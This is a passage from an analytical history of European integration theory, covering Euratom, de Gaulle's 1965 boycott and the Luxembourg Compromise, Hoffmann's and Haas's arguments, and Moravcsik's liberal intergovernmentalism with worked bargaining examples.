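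The choice of reactor divided the members further. French reactors ran on natural uranium, which France could mine at home, while American reactors ran on enriched uranium. France wanted independence in fuel and technology. Its partners had no weapons programmes and little interest in such independence, so they bought American reactors and fuel. Euratom signed an agreement with the United States in November 1958 to build power reactors with American fuel, but the programme went badly. In 1969, after de Gaulle had left office, the French nuclear industry abandoned natural uranium as too expensive.

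Euratom's Commission could not settle these disputes. Unlike the High Authority, which had its own revenue, it depended on national contributions, and governments wanted to get back roughly what they paid in. The Joint Research Centre was divided among sites in Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. West Germany refused to pay Euratom's prices for nuclear material, which were well above world market prices. Étienne Hirsch, the French federalist who had led the Commission since 1959, wanted much stronger powers. He offended de Gaulle by personally approaching the United States in 1961 and lost his post the following year.

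The original economic case for Euratom was also weakening. Fear of an oil shortage receded, and new deposits turned a scarcity of uranium into a surplus. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a study based on business and government archives, dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and its stagnation to 1967–1969. Euratom then concentrated on research such as nuclear fusion and gave up on building a European nuclear industry.

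Euratom's inspections did work. Skogmar concludes that its main use became checking that West Germany still had no nuclear weapons, until the country joined the worldwide Non-Proliferation Treaty. These checks helped Germany's neighbours considerably, but they created no pressure to integrate anything else.

### Survival, skipped steps and missing interests

Intergovernmentalists argue that in both cases governments refused to share what they thought their survival depended on. Hoffmann later turned this point into a general distinction between high and low politics. French policy on the bomb fits this account very well. The Defence Community fits it less well, since all six governments signed the treaty and four parliaments ratified it. An intergovernmentalist can answer that France had the most to lose, because West Germany had no army to give up and the smaller states could not defend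 themselves alone. This answer is reasonable, but Parsons offers evidence that French deputies of the same party disagreed about France's interests.

Survival also explains only part of what happened to Euratom. Its members' arguments about fuel prices and the location of laboratories were mostly about money. Moravcsik's emphasis on economic interests explains them better than Hoffmann's emphasis on sovereignty, although France's choice of reactor was tied to military independence.

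A neofunctionalist can reply that the Defence Community skipped the gradual steps that the theory requires. Mitrany had advised against challenging sovereignty directly even before the French vote, and a common army challenges it about as directly as possible. But Haas published his theory four years after the vote, so he cannot be credited with predicting the result. Monnet, whose method Haas was trying to turn into a theory, had proposed the army himself.

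A similar defence of neofunctionalism is that Euratom stalled because it lacked organised interests with a stake in it. Haas argued in 1958 that interest groups drive integration, and Monnet had chosen atomic energy partly because no such groups stood in the way. Anyone applying the theory strictly should therefore have expected Euratom to struggle. Moravcsik points out that Haas instead treated progress on nuclear energy as evidence of spillover from coal and steel. He also complains more generally that neofunctionalists explained such failures by adding obstacles like nationalism, without saying how these related to spillover.

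The reply also contains a factual error. German industry was organised enough to fight Euratom before it existed, and by the 1960s the sector had electricity companies, reactor builders and powerful national atomic agencies. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* identifies the differences between national industries as a serious obstacle to a common reactor design. There were many organised interests around Euratom, but most could get more from their own governments or from American suppliers. Few had a reason to start supporting it, as German union leaders had done with the Coal and Steel Community.

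## De Gaulle's boycott of 1965 and the retreat of spillover theory

By the end of 1964 the Economic Community seemed to support neofunctionalism much better than coal or atomic energy did. Its customs union was ahead of schedule, and in December the six governments agreed on a common price for cereals, which was central to the common agricultural policy. Charles de Gaulle, who had led France since 1958, disliked supranational institutions but had pressed his partners hard to finish the farm policy. The Commission tried to use his interest in that policy to win powers he opposed, and he responded by keeping French ministers out of the Council for seven months.

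### The package of March 1965

After the cereals agreement, the Council asked the Commission to propose how to pay for the farm policy until 1970. The Commission, led by Walter Hallstein, replied with three linked proposals. A European fund would gradually take over the whole cost of supporting farmers. The Community would receive its own revenue from import charges, taking over the levies on farm goods in 1967 and customs duties in stages up to 1973. The European Parliament, whose members still came from national parliaments, would gain real influence over the budget. If the Commission accepted Parliament's amendments, five of the six governments would have to agree to overturn them.

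France wanted the farm fund, which would benefit it most, but not the Commission's other two proposals. Bajon uses archival evidence in *The European Commissioners and the Empty Chair Crisis of 1965-66* to explain why the Commission tied the three together. Some commissioners feared that France would accept the farm levies, which its partners would mostly pay, and then block the transfer of customs duties. Several national parliaments would approve Community revenue only if the European Parliament could supervise it. Hallstein also reminded his colleagues that package deals had worked before, and thought a large opening proposal would leave room to bargain. Robert Marjolin, a French commissioner, warned of "a great institutional battle" with France but lost the argument.

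On 24 March Hallstein described the plan to the European Parliament before the governments had received it. This annoyed the ministers, and the French most of all.

### Seven months without France

The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, chaired the Council meeting of 28 to 30 June. He wanted to settle only farm finance, because the existing arrangement expired at midnight on 30 June. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands insisted on discussing the whole package. They were under pressure from their own parliaments, and van Middelaar (2008) explains in *Spanning the River* that they did not want to give France something for nothing two years after de Gaulle had vetoed British membership. Ministers usually stopped the clock at such deadlines and bargained through the night. This time Couve closed the meeting at two in the morning and announced a serious crisis. On 6 July de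 Gaulle recalled France's representatives.

De Gaulle wanted to prevent majority voting as well as defeat the package. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Council would start deciding matters such as grain prices and trade agreements by majority vote on 1 January 1966. He privately called the quarrel over farm finance an "unexpected pretext" for stopping this. In September he attacked majority voting in public, and in October Couve demanded a complete revision of the treaty.

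The other five governments went on meeting as the Council but took no major decisions, and France approved the routine ones in writing. In October the five secretly signed a declaration that the treaty must not change, and showed it to the French. The largest French farmers' federation, afraid that its members would lose their subsidies, urged them to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election that December. He won only 44 per cent in the first round and 55 per cent in the run-off. Between the two rounds he let it be known that France would meet its partners. The six ministers met in Luxembourg in January, without the Commission.

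### The Luxembourg Compromise

In their statement at the end of January 1966, the ministers said that when a majority decision affected the "very important interests" of any member, they would try within a reasonable time to find a solution that all could accept. France added that in such cases the discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. All six noted that they disagreed about what should happen if no agreement came, and that this disagreement did not prevent them from going back to work.

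The compromise gave no government a legal right of veto. In practice, a government would declare that a very important interest was at stake, and the others would refrain from voting. They did so when France first made such a claim, and the other five governments soon made claims of their own. Nobody had defined a very important interest, so at first each government decided for itself what counted as one. Van Middelaar estimates that governments formally invoked the compromise only about ten times in fifteen years, but knowing that they could was enough to stop most votes, and hundreds of Commission proposals got stuck. The Council voted between six and ten times from 1966 to 1974, about 35 times in the next five years and about 90 times from 1980 to 1984.

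The five had opposed a veto but put up with one because the Community could not enforce a decision on an unwilling government. Couve asked whether the Commission or the member states would face the revolt of German farmers if the others fixed the price of grain against Germany's wishes. The veto also had limits. In May 1982 Britain tried to block annual farm prices it had already agreed to, because it was unhappy about the Community budget. The majority held that a government's vital interest had to concern the matter under discussion, and for the first time it outvoted a member that had invoked the compromise.

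Bajon regards the outcome as confirming the status quo. De Gaulle stopped the Commission's new powers but got neither a revised treaty nor formal limits on the Commission. Hallstein left office early, in 1967, after French pressure. However, much of his package returned in 1970, a year after de Gaulle resigned, when the governments gave the Community its own revenue and gave Parliament a say over a small part of the budget. Neofunctionalists can count the crisis as a delay rather than a defeat. But France agreed largely because it wanted permanent farm funding in place before Britain joined, and the informal veto remained.

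### The Commission as a test of the theory

Hallstein linked the three proposals in an attempt at cultivated spillover, much as Haas had described it. White (2003) argues in *Theory Guiding Practice* that the resemblance was no coincidence. Hallstein's chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Narjes, questioned the neofunctionalist Stuart Scheingold about the theory over lunch in the winter before the crisis, and gave Leon Lindberg the impression that he saw the two academics as consultants. In a handwritten draft of a lecture in February 1965, Hallstein singled out Lindberg's writings as some of the best political science on the Community. In the lecture itself, he compared economic policy to the alphabet, describing it as a whole whose inner unity was stronger than the arbitrary will of politicians. In March he told an American official that the farm market had made France's tie to the Community irreversible,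 even for de Gaulle. Lindberg wrote in the same year that an "empty chair policy" would meet overwhelming opposition from French elites.

This is good evidence that Hallstein knew the theory, but weaker evidence that it led him to propose the package. He had held similar ideas before he read Lindberg, and the neofunctionalists had built their theory partly by watching the Commission. Bajon's minutes also give ordinary tactical reasons for linking the proposals. Richard Mayne, a former adviser to Hallstein, doubted that the academics had much influence. For testing neofunctionalism, though, what Hallstein had read matters less than the fact that he used its recommended method under conditions that he and Lindberg both considered favourable.

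The method failed. Jean Monnet recalled that Marjolin had warned the other commissioners, "For de Gaulle your logic is a trap, and he'll smash it." Lindberg was right that a boycott would be damaging, since the farmers turned against de Gaulle, much as neofunctionalists would expect of a group with a stake in integration. Their votes helped bring him back to negotiations but did not make him accept the package or majority voting.

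In 1967 Haas partly blamed tactics. He thought a Commission president should suggest policies that merely "happened" to be integrative, rather than an open scheme that would provoke opponents. Hallstein was certainly tactless, but subtlety might not have helped much, because de Gaulle's government hardly needed his speeches to alert it to the federal potential of the Treaty of Rome. By early 1963 a Belgian newspaper had published a leaked French memorandum on how to neutralise that potential.

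### Hoffmann's argument from diversity

Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist who had grown up in France, gave the best-known explanation of why the method had failed. His *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) starts from the diversity of states, which differ in their domestic politics, history, geography and aims abroad. The members of a region also belong to a worldwide system of states, and outside events pull them in different directions. In 1966, for example, France left NATO's military command while West Germany continued to rely on American protection. Neither could treat European integration as separate from its relations with the United States.

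Hoffmann then asks what could overcome this diversity. In earlier centuries, strong states had conquered weak ones, or fear of conquest had driven weak states to unite. Nuclear weapons had made major war too dangerous for either to happen in Western Europe. Governments would therefore have to give up their independence by choice, but ordinary cooperation could give them most of what they could not provide alone.

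Hoffmann distinguished "high politics", meaning foreign policy, defence and the use of force, from questions of economic welfare. Monnet's method relied on governments accepting occasional losses because they expected to gain overall. This can work for tariffs or farm prices, where the stakes are mostly money and a government that loses one year can hope to recover the next. Hoffmann thought that governments would not accept such a trade on vital issues. A state that loses control of its defence may not be able to get it back, and farm subsidies would not make up for the loss. Governments therefore prefer to rely on themselves, even though this is also risky, because they at least control the risk.

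Hoffmann also expected resistance to grow as integration succeeded. Integrationists hoped to eat sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke, but he wrote that an artichoke has a heart and that governments would become more watchful as the leaves disappeared. Governments could agree on tariffs without agreeing on what a united Europe was for, but they could not have a common foreign policy without agreeing on that purpose. This prediction of growing resistance directly contradicts functional spillover, in which each step makes the next one harder to refuse.

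Hoffmann's account fits de Gaulle's refusal to accept majority voting in exchange for farm money. Yet the package concerned farm spending, customs revenue and budget procedure, none of which is high politics in the usual sense. Hoffmann acknowledged that quarrels over high politics could "infect" economic questions. But if farm finance becomes high politics once a president objects to it, calling it high politics does not explain his objection.

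The boundary has also moved the other way. Niemann and Schmitter describe how the plan for free movement within the single market led governments to cooperate on visas, asylum and policing. A state that stops checking people at its internal borders depends on its neighbours to check them at the external ones. Control over who enters the country is surely among a state's most vital interests, and so is the national currency, which most members later gave up. Hoffmann's distinction can explain such cases only if someone says beforehand which issues are vital. He also predicted that halfway arrangements "must either snowball or roll back", but for sixty years the Community and then the Union have done neither permanently.

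### Conditions for spillover outside Europe

Neofunctionalists had begun to qualify their theory before the boycott. Haas and Schmitter (1964), in *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration*, asked whether economic union leads automatically to political unity, and applied the question to Latin America. They wrote that the most famous precedent, the nineteenth-century German customs union, had led to political union mainly because of Prussia's size and its willingness to accept short-term losses to keep its partners satisfied, and that even then it took a short war.

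They listed nine conditions. Four were background conditions, which described the countries before they formed a union:

- how similar the members were in size and power;
- how much they already traded and dealt with one another;
- how pluralist their societies were, meaning how freely organised groups competed for influence;
- how far the aims of their elites were compatible.

Two more conditions were what the governments wanted from the union when they founded it and how much power they gave its institutions. The last three concerned how the union then worked, namely its style of decision-making, the growth of transactions between members, and the ability of governments to adapt when something went wrong. The more favourable the conditions, the more likely an economic union was to become political.

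Most Latin American countries lacked the strong, independent interest groups that Haas had studied in Europe. Haas and Schmitter thought that economists and planners in government service, the *técnicos*, might partly take their place. They also thought that if some members gained more than others, the resulting crisis might persuade governments to give the union more to do, or it might lead them to downgrade its institutions, in which case the union would disintegrate.

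The Central American Common Market did well at first. Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua founded it in 1960, Costa Rica joined soon after, and trade among the five grew several times over during the decade. But most of the new industry went to Guatemala and El Salvador, and Honduras felt cheated. In July 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war, mainly over Salvadoran migrants whom Honduras was driving off the land. At the end of 1970 Honduras put tariffs back on its neighbours' goods. The larger Latin American Free Trade Association missed its targets, and in 1980 its members replaced it with a looser arrangement.

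East Africa is a harder case for neofunctionalists, because it began with more integration than the six had in 1958. Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika had inherited a common market, a common currency and joint railways from British rule. In June 1963 their leaders promised to form a federation by the end of the year. They never did, and in 1966 the three countries introduced separate currencies. Kenya had attracted most of the industry, so a new treaty in 1967 let the other two protect some of theirs. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to meet him. The East African Community collapsed in 1977.

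In both regions the members gained unequally and governments failed to adapt, as Haas and Schmitter had warned could happen. Hoffmann's supporters can point out that a war and a coup caused much of the damage, and that shared economic interests did not prevent either. Niemann and Schmitter now accept that neofunctionalism assumes fairly developed and diversified economies and democratic government, so it is much less general than Haas first intended.

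### Names for what was not spillover

In 1970 Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, stopped treating spillover as the normal response to a crisis. Governments could change the number of areas a union covered, the authority of its institutions, or both, and either could rise or fall. He listed spillover, in which both increase, and six other outcomes.

| Outcome | What governments do |
|---|---|
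| Spill-around | Cover more areas without giving the institutions more authority |
| Build-up | Give the institutions more authority in the areas they already cover |
| Retrenchment | Give the institutions more authority, but in fewer areas |
| Muddle-about | Let officials discuss more subjects while reducing their power to decide |
| Spill-back | Reduce both the areas covered and the institutions' authority |
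| Encapsulation | Make small adjustments and otherwise leave things as they are |

### Haas calls his theory obsolete

In a new preface to *The Uniting of Europe* in 1968, Haas conceded that he had left the "dramatic-political" leader, who pursues national greatness rather than incremental gains in welfare, out of his theory. De Gaulle was the obvious example. Haas had come to think that support for integration based on material advantage was shallow, and that such a leader could override it. He also admitted that he had neglected the world outside the region.

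By the mid-1970s Haas was calling the theory obsolete in Western Europe and obsolescent elsewhere, now mainly because of events outside the region. The dollar's break with gold in 1971 and the oil crisis of 1973 had upset every European economy, and a regional body could not solve either problem alone. Governments dealt with some issues through the Community, others through wider organisations and others by themselves. Neofunctionalists had assumed that people would keep taking small steps toward known goals within one region. Haas now thought governments were unsure of their goals and of how one problem affected another, and he wanted to make the study of regional integration part of a broader study of interdependence.

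Haas partly withdrew his earlier verdict against neofunctionalism near the end of his life, after integration had revived in the 1980s. In an introduction published in 2004, he wrote that the theory was "no longer obsolescent", because later scholars had improved it with ideas from the study of institutions. He also suggested that it could form part of constructivism, which explains people's interests by their ideas and their dealings with one another, but he did not revive the claim that spillover was automatic.

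### More accurate or harder to refute?

The 1964 conditions made the theory more accurate. They help explain why six industrial democracies got further than three newly independent states, one of which had most of the industry. They also predict that a union of very unequal members with weak interest groups should not become a political community. But there were nine conditions and only a handful of regional unions to study in the 1960s, and Haas and Schmitter had no firm way to weigh one condition against another. Three of the nine, including the ability of governments to adapt, can be judged only once the union is operating, when a prediction is of little use.

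Schmitter's list is more open to Moravcsik's complaint that neofunctionalists kept adjusting their theory to events until it no longer gave research a clear direction. The list has a name for almost anything governments might do, so it explains an outcome only if it also specifies what makes that outcome more likely than the others. Schmitter did propose such conditions, but the categories are hard to apply. After 1966, for example, the six completed their customs union and extended the farm policy while rarely voting, which one scholar could call spill-around and another encapsulation. The definitions have also shifted. Niemann and Schmitter describe muddle-about as an attempt to keep cooperation going without changing the institutions, which is very close to what encapsulation meant in 1970.

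Haas's bold, clear prediction in 1958 that a political community would soon form was wrong. Later versions of the theory are more believable mainly because they predict less. The boycott does support the modest claim that integration creates groups that will punish a government for walking out. French farmers did this to de Gaulle in 1965, though he still returned with a veto.

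## The major treaties as bargains: liberal intergovernmentalism

Hoffmann explained why governments would refuse to integrate further, but he said less about why they had already integrated so much. His former student Andrew Moravcsik took up that question in a 1993 article and then in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). The book covers five negotiations, concentrating on Britain, France and Germany: the Treaty of Rome, the common agricultural policy, the European Monetary System, the Single European Act and the Maastricht Treaty. Moravcsik concluded that these governments integrated mainly to serve powerful economic interests at home, and that they understood what they were agreeing to.

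Moravcsik divides each negotiation into three stages and explains each one separately, because a government's reasons for wanting an agreement may not explain the terms it gets. At each stage he compares his explanation with older ones.

| Stage | Moravcsik's explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Governments form preferences | Domestic groups' interests in the issue under negotiation | Security, national prestige or belief in a federal Europe |
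| Governments bargain | Some need the agreement more than others | Supranational officials supply ideas and mediate |
| Governments choose institutions | They need to make their promises credible | Federalist belief, or the need for expert management |

### What governments want

Moravcsik uses "preference" to mean a ranking of possible results. A minister's negotiating position may change many times while the ranking behind it stays the same. He traces preferences to "issue-specific interdependence", meaning how other countries' policies help or hurt groups at home in the field under negotiation. French wheat growers cared about German barriers to wheat, so the French government did too. The rival view is that governments start from a general aim, such as containing Germany or building a federation, and apply it to every subject.

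Some groups have much more influence than others. *Liberal intergovernmentalism and its critics* (Kleine and Pollack, 2018) explains that firms with a lot to gain or lose will organise and lobby, while people who each stand to lose a little usually will not. Governments also weigh producers' demands against the budget and regulatory aims. When nobody can tell who will gain from a decision, few groups lobby and leaders can follow their own convictions. Moravcsik therefore expects ideology to matter in disputes over the powers of the European Parliament but not much in disputes over tariffs. In his reply to reviewers in *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999), he estimated that geopolitics had an exceptional influence on about a fifth of the national preferences he studied.

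Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis (1999), in *Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam*, tested the theory on the next treaty, agreed in 1997. They found that most governments' positions varied with the subject, whereas general aims would have led each government to favour or oppose integration in every field. Germany took a disproportionate share of the EU's immigrants and wanted a common immigration policy, while Britain and Ireland had firmer control of their borders and opposed one. Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis also followed British, French and German positions on 40 issues for about a year, and found reversals in only six of the 120 cases. This stability suggests that governments knew what they wanted, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than the variation between subjects, because a government with fixed ideological aims would have been just as consistent.

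### What each side could do without a deal

Moravcsik argues that the terms of an agreement depend on how much each government needs it. He took this idea of asymmetrical interdependence from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. A government that could manage well alone or with other partners has little to lose by refusing, so the others have to offer it more.

His first version of the theory, in 1991, assumed lowest-common-denominator bargaining, in which governments go only as far as the least willing of them will accept. The 1998 book replaced this with a model from the mathematician John Nash. Let u1 and u2 be what two governments get from an agreement, and d1 and d2 what they would have without one. In Nash's solution, they choose the division that maximises

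(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

Each bracket is one government's gain from agreeing. Suppose the two governments can share 100 units if they agree, but without a deal the first would have 40 and the second 10. Agreement then creates 50 extra units. The product is largest when each government gets half of these, which leaves the first with 65 and the second with 35. The product is then 25 × 25, or 625, whereas a division of 60 and 40 would give 20 × 30, or 600. The first government gets nearly twice as much as the second only because it would have more without a deal.

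Now suppose the second government finds another trading partner, which raises its outside option from 10 to 30. Agreement then creates only 30 extra units. Each side gets 15 of them, so the shares become 55 and 45. The second government gains 10 units because it has a better alternative to agreement. A threat of exclusion has the opposite effect. If the first government could form a union with others that left the second with nothing, the second's outside option would fall from 10 to 0 and the shares would be 70 and 30.

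The older model gave too little weight to the possibility that governments might go ahead without a reluctant partner. At Maastricht, eleven governments agreed on social policy without Britain. Pine reports in *European integration* that the political scientist Anthony Forster used this case against Moravcsik's claim that governments have to compromise with the least willing among them. The case counts against the 1993 article. The Nash version can explain it better, because Britain preferred to stay out and the other eleven still had an agreement worth making.

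In this simple form, the model assumes that governments know one another's alternatives, waste none of the possible gains and can divide them freely. Moravcsik thinks European negotiations come close enough to these conditions, since governments are well informed and can compensate one another with money or concessions on other issues. He therefore sees little need for the Commission to mediate, a view neofunctionalists dispute. A harder problem is that nobody can directly measure what a treaty is worth to a government. If scholars infer that a government had a good alternative because it got good terms, they cannot then use that alternative to explain the terms, so they need independent evidence of it.

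### Promises that later governments will keep

Governments that have reached a bargain may still be tempted to break it. Suppose two governments agree to stop subsidising their own producers, and each gains 10 a year if both comply. If one secretly pays subsidies while the other complies, the cheat gains 14 and the other gains 2. If both cheat, each gains 4. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each government gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both are likely to cheat and end up with 4 instead of 10.

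The two governments can escape this problem by letting the Commission investigate subsidies and the Court rule against offenders. If a violation reliably lowers a government's payoff by 5, cheating on an honest partner yields 9, less than the 10 it would get by complying. Both governments give up some control, but if they value that loss at 1 each, they still have 9 instead of 4. They have no reason to give the Commission power over taxes or wages as well, because they would lose more control without making the promise about subsidies any safer. Moravcsik expects governments to delegate only as much as they need to make their commitments credible.

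A government may also distrust its own successors. A finance minister who wants low inflation may suspect that a later minister will cut interest rates to win an election. If lenders suspect the same, they will charge higher interest from the start. An independent central bank makes the promise of low inflation more believable, and the government can hand over control of interest rates while keeping control of taxes and spending.

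Not all delegation solves this kind of problem. Fritz Scharpf pointed out in the 1999 symposium that once governments have agreed on a common product standard, they all benefit from applying it. They may let the Commission or a private standards body write the details simply because negotiating each one would take too long. Moravcsik later included such coordination in his theory. In 2018 he admitted that the book had exaggerated how far governments need supranational institutions to keep their bargains, since they can often use informal rules or domestic law instead.

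### Farmers, the Treaty of Rome and the price of grain

In Moravcsik's account of the Treaty of Rome, Germany wanted markets for its manufactures and France wanted markets for its farm surpluses. French industry supported the Economic Community only cautiously, and he calls the farmers' support "decisive". But Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, point out that, according to his own book, French farmers seem to have preferred long-term contracts with Germany and disliked supranational institutions. Moravcsik also paraphrases Robert Marjolin, then a French negotiator, as saying that farmers may have needed some encouragement from the government. If so, farmers' support helped the government ratify the treaty, but it does not explain why the government chose a Community.

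Germany's choice was not purely economic either. Its exporters could have sold to more countries in the wider free trade area Britain proposed. Moravcsik accepts that geopolitical motives helped lead Germany to choose the smaller customs union with France, and argues that these motives could influence the decision because Germany's core economic interests were already satisfied.

Moravcsik's case is stronger for the common agricultural policy. France grew more food than it could sell at home, and paying farmers for the surplus would have strained the national budget. Germany imported much of its food from outside the Community at low world prices. A common tariff and common subsidies would redirect German buyers to French grain and make France's partners share the cost. According to Moravcsik, de Gaulle pressed for the policy even though French farm groups were hesitant.

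*Negotiating the Common Agricultural Policy* treats the result as a puzzle because it was so favourable to France. France wanted the farm policy more than Germany did, so the bargaining model seems to predict a result that favoured Germany. However, the two governments were also bargaining over industrial tariffs. By 1960 France was holding up faster tariff cuts on manufactures until the talks on farming advanced, and it let its partners know that it might leave the Community. Germany therefore had to consider what it would lose in industrial trade as well as what it would pay for grain.

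### De Gaulle's motives

Moravcsik's most disputed claim is that de Gaulle's European policy had more to do with selling grain than with national greatness. *De Gaulle Between Grain and Grandeur* (2000) sets this claim against more than two thousand books and articles, almost all of which present de Gaulle as a visionary. Moravcsik argues that de Gaulle's grand vision had little effect on his main decisions about the Economic Community, though he does not deny that de Gaulle had such a vision or that it may have guided his policy on NATO and nuclear weapons.

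De Gaulle's veto of British membership in January 1963 is the best test of this argument. The historian Marc Trachtenberg objected that Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was by then ready to make sweeping concessions on farming, so farming could not have been the reason. Moravcsik (2000), in *Beyond Grain and Grandeur*, accepts that Macmillan was ready to concede, but says that no concession could have solved de Gaulle's problem. The six did not set common farm prices until the mid-1960s or agree on permanent financing until 1970. If Britain had joined before then, later British governments could have obstructed both, whatever Macmillan had promised.

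This use of the theory is ingenious, and it fits France's later insistence on settling farm financing before Britain joined. But Georges Pompidou had succeeded de Gaulle by then, and he might have changed French policy for other reasons.

De Gaulle's words allow more than one interpretation. Moravcsik (2012), in *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, notes that de Gaulle spoke about British membership for nearly 1,900 words when announcing the veto and barely mentioned defence. He talked mainly about trade, and stressed that Britain's cheap food imports and its subsidies to farmers were incompatible with the Community's system. He also warned of "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction". Moravcsik takes this as a reference to trade talks, in which he thinks the United States would have divided the Europeans. The warning could just as easily express the wish for political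 independence that other historians attribute to de Gaulle.

Writers of the time, such as Miriam Camps, thought that de Gaulle became aggressive about farming only after his plans for political cooperation failed in 1962 and 1963. The main one, the Fouchet Plan, would have had the six governments coordinate their foreign policies without supranational institutions. Moravcsik replies that France had defended its farm interests firmly since 1958 and was issuing ultimatums by 1960. He also notes that French policy toward the Community did not change when the plan collapsed. This is good evidence against Camps's version, though de Gaulle could have had geopolitical reasons for wanting a strong farm policy from the beginning.

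Moravcsik went further and called the Fouchet Plan largely a "deliberate deception" that made de Gaulle look more European while he pursued French commercial interests. Moravcsik acknowledged in 2000 that the evidence for this claim was thin, and by 2012 he had moderated it.

Historians also found errors in Moravcsik's use of sources. In 2000 he conceded seven errors or omissions, including leaving out two sentences about possible geopolitical motives from the 1963 press conference. Lieshout, Segers and van der Vleuten checked the book's references on French policy in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and The Choice for Europe* (2004). According to Hooghe and Marks, in the appendix to *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* (2019), the 2004 article judged 127 of 221 references to be inaccurate. Many of the sources cited in these references dealt with a different topic or a different set of negotiations,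 and Moravcsik had taken statements in others out of context. Hooghe and Marks add that the argument about deception rests on one memorandum, by de Gaulle's aide Alain Peyrefitte, which Moravcsik had cited at second hand. They also write that, as of 2019, he had not answered the 2004 article.

These are serious faults because Moravcsik claimed to handle evidence with unusual rigour. He told his reviewers in 1999 that the primary evidence on de Gaulle ran about five to one in favour of economic motives, but such a count means little if the references are unreliable. Other historians, however, have reached similar conclusions from their own archival work. Moravcsik cites Alan Milward and Frances Lynch, as well as Piers Ludlow, who explained the veto geopolitically in 1997 but later stressed French trade and farming. Moravcsik says most specialists on de Gaulle's policy toward the Community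 now agree with him, though he admits that general histories of French foreign policy mostly do not.

The boycott of 1965 is harder to explain by farm exports alone, because it put the farm policy at risk. A defender of Moravcsik could reply that majority voting would have let the other members reopen decisions on farm prices. If that was de Gaulle's reason, he did not convince farmers of it. Farm exports probably explain why he stayed in a Community whose institutions he disliked, but they do not show that any other French government would have sought the same objectives, as Moravcsik once claimed.

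### From the monetary system to the euro

In 1978 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president, proposed the European Monetary System, in which most members would keep their exchange rates within narrow limits. The mark had been rising against other European currencies, which made German exports more expensive. France had higher inflation and wanted help reducing it.

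Governments negotiating the European Monetary System disagreed about who should act when currencies drifted apart. France and Italy wanted countries with strong currencies to share the burden. The Bundesbank, West Germany's independent central bank, feared that this would import inflation, and in practice the system left most of the adjustment to countries with weak currencies. Italy and Ireland received subsidised loans in return for joining. The outcome is close to what the bargaining model predicts, because Germany could manage without the system more easily than its partners could.

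Moravcsik's theory of preferences fits the monetary system less well. Manufacturers often cannot tell which exchange-rate policy would suit them best, so he takes each government's attitude to inflation as given. Scharpf pointed out that in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, the Bundesbank moved the German government away from what industrial producers wanted. Moravcsik agreed that he had not fully reconciled the role of central banks with a theory in which social groups shape policy.

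Germany also had the better alternative to an agreement when governments negotiated the common currency. Under the monetary system, the Bundesbank in effect set interest rates for its neighbours, who had to follow or devalue. France wanted a European central bank where it would have a vote. Germany agreed on condition that the new bank would be independent and give priority to stable prices, that countries would have to meet limits on inflation, deficits and debt before joining, and that members would not be liable for one another's debts. France also wanted ministers to have more influence over economic policy. It got little of this, but it did get a firm deadline of 1 January 1999 for the currency to start among the countries that qualified.

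The independence of the European Central Bank is a good example of credible commitment. Germans worried that governments with a history of inflation would accept strict rules at Maastricht and relax them later. An independent bank gave some protection against this, because ministers could not instruct it and could change its mandate only by a new treaty.

Moravcsik argues that Germany, though comfortable with the existing system, agreed to replace it because it expected a more competitive currency, while countries with weaker currencies expected lower interest rates. The best-known alternative explanation is that Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted the euro to reassure France about German unification. In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, Kohl agreed to open treaty negotiations on the currency within a year. However, governments had already set up the committee that planned the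 currency by June 1988, when almost nobody expected unification. Unification therefore did not start the project, though it may have made Germany more willing to commit to it.

Moravcsik's own assessment of the economics also creates a difficulty for his account. Jupille and Parsons point out that in his 1998 book he calls it unclear whether the euro's benefits exceeded its costs for any single country, yet attributes national preferences mainly to lasting economic interests. He later added that governments had concentrated on short-term gains and discounted the longer-term risks. This helps explain the decision but concedes part of Pierson's argument about short-sighted governments. In 2018 Moravcsik wrote that hardly any state would join the euro if it could choose again, yet none leaves.

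### Are treaties the easy cases?

Scharpf, like Pierson, objected to Moravcsik's focus on negotiations between governments. He added that all five cases concerned economic integration, so economic interests would naturally influence them. Each decision also needed unanimity, so bargaining power was bound to affect the result. Scharpf thought Moravcsik's conclusions were so plausible for such cases that it was hard to take the rival explanations as seriously as Moravcsik did.

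Moravcsik replied that most writers on European integration did not find his conclusions obvious. This is a fair defence of his conclusions about preferences, since nearly everyone who had written about de Gaulle thought that geopolitics had decided his policy even on trade and farming. It is a weaker defence of his conclusion that governments are important, since a study of treaty conferences could hardly fail to find that. He also replied that he had set out to explain major bargains between governments, not the whole of European integration.

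Much integration happened outside those bargains, and Scharpf gave transport as an example. The book reports that talks on liberalising transport were deadlocked in the 1960s, and that France and Germany still opposed liberalisation in later treaty negotiations. But in the late 1980s and the 1990s, the Commission and the Court brought air, road and rail transport under European competition law. A reader who looked only at treaty negotiations would not learn how this happened. The book also says little about the growth of European law, as *European Legal Integration* (2018) observes.

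In a related criticism, Daniel Wincott argued in 1995 that many of the supposed innovations of the Single European Act were already everyday practice in the Community, so the treaty partly recorded existing changes. Moravcsik answered that such practices, for example in environmental policy, had themselves begun with ministers or heads of government. Pine complains that Moravcsik offered no evidence for this. If Moravcsik is right, governments still initiated the changes, but his sequence of grand bargains followed by consolidation is too simple.

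### How much the whole theory explains

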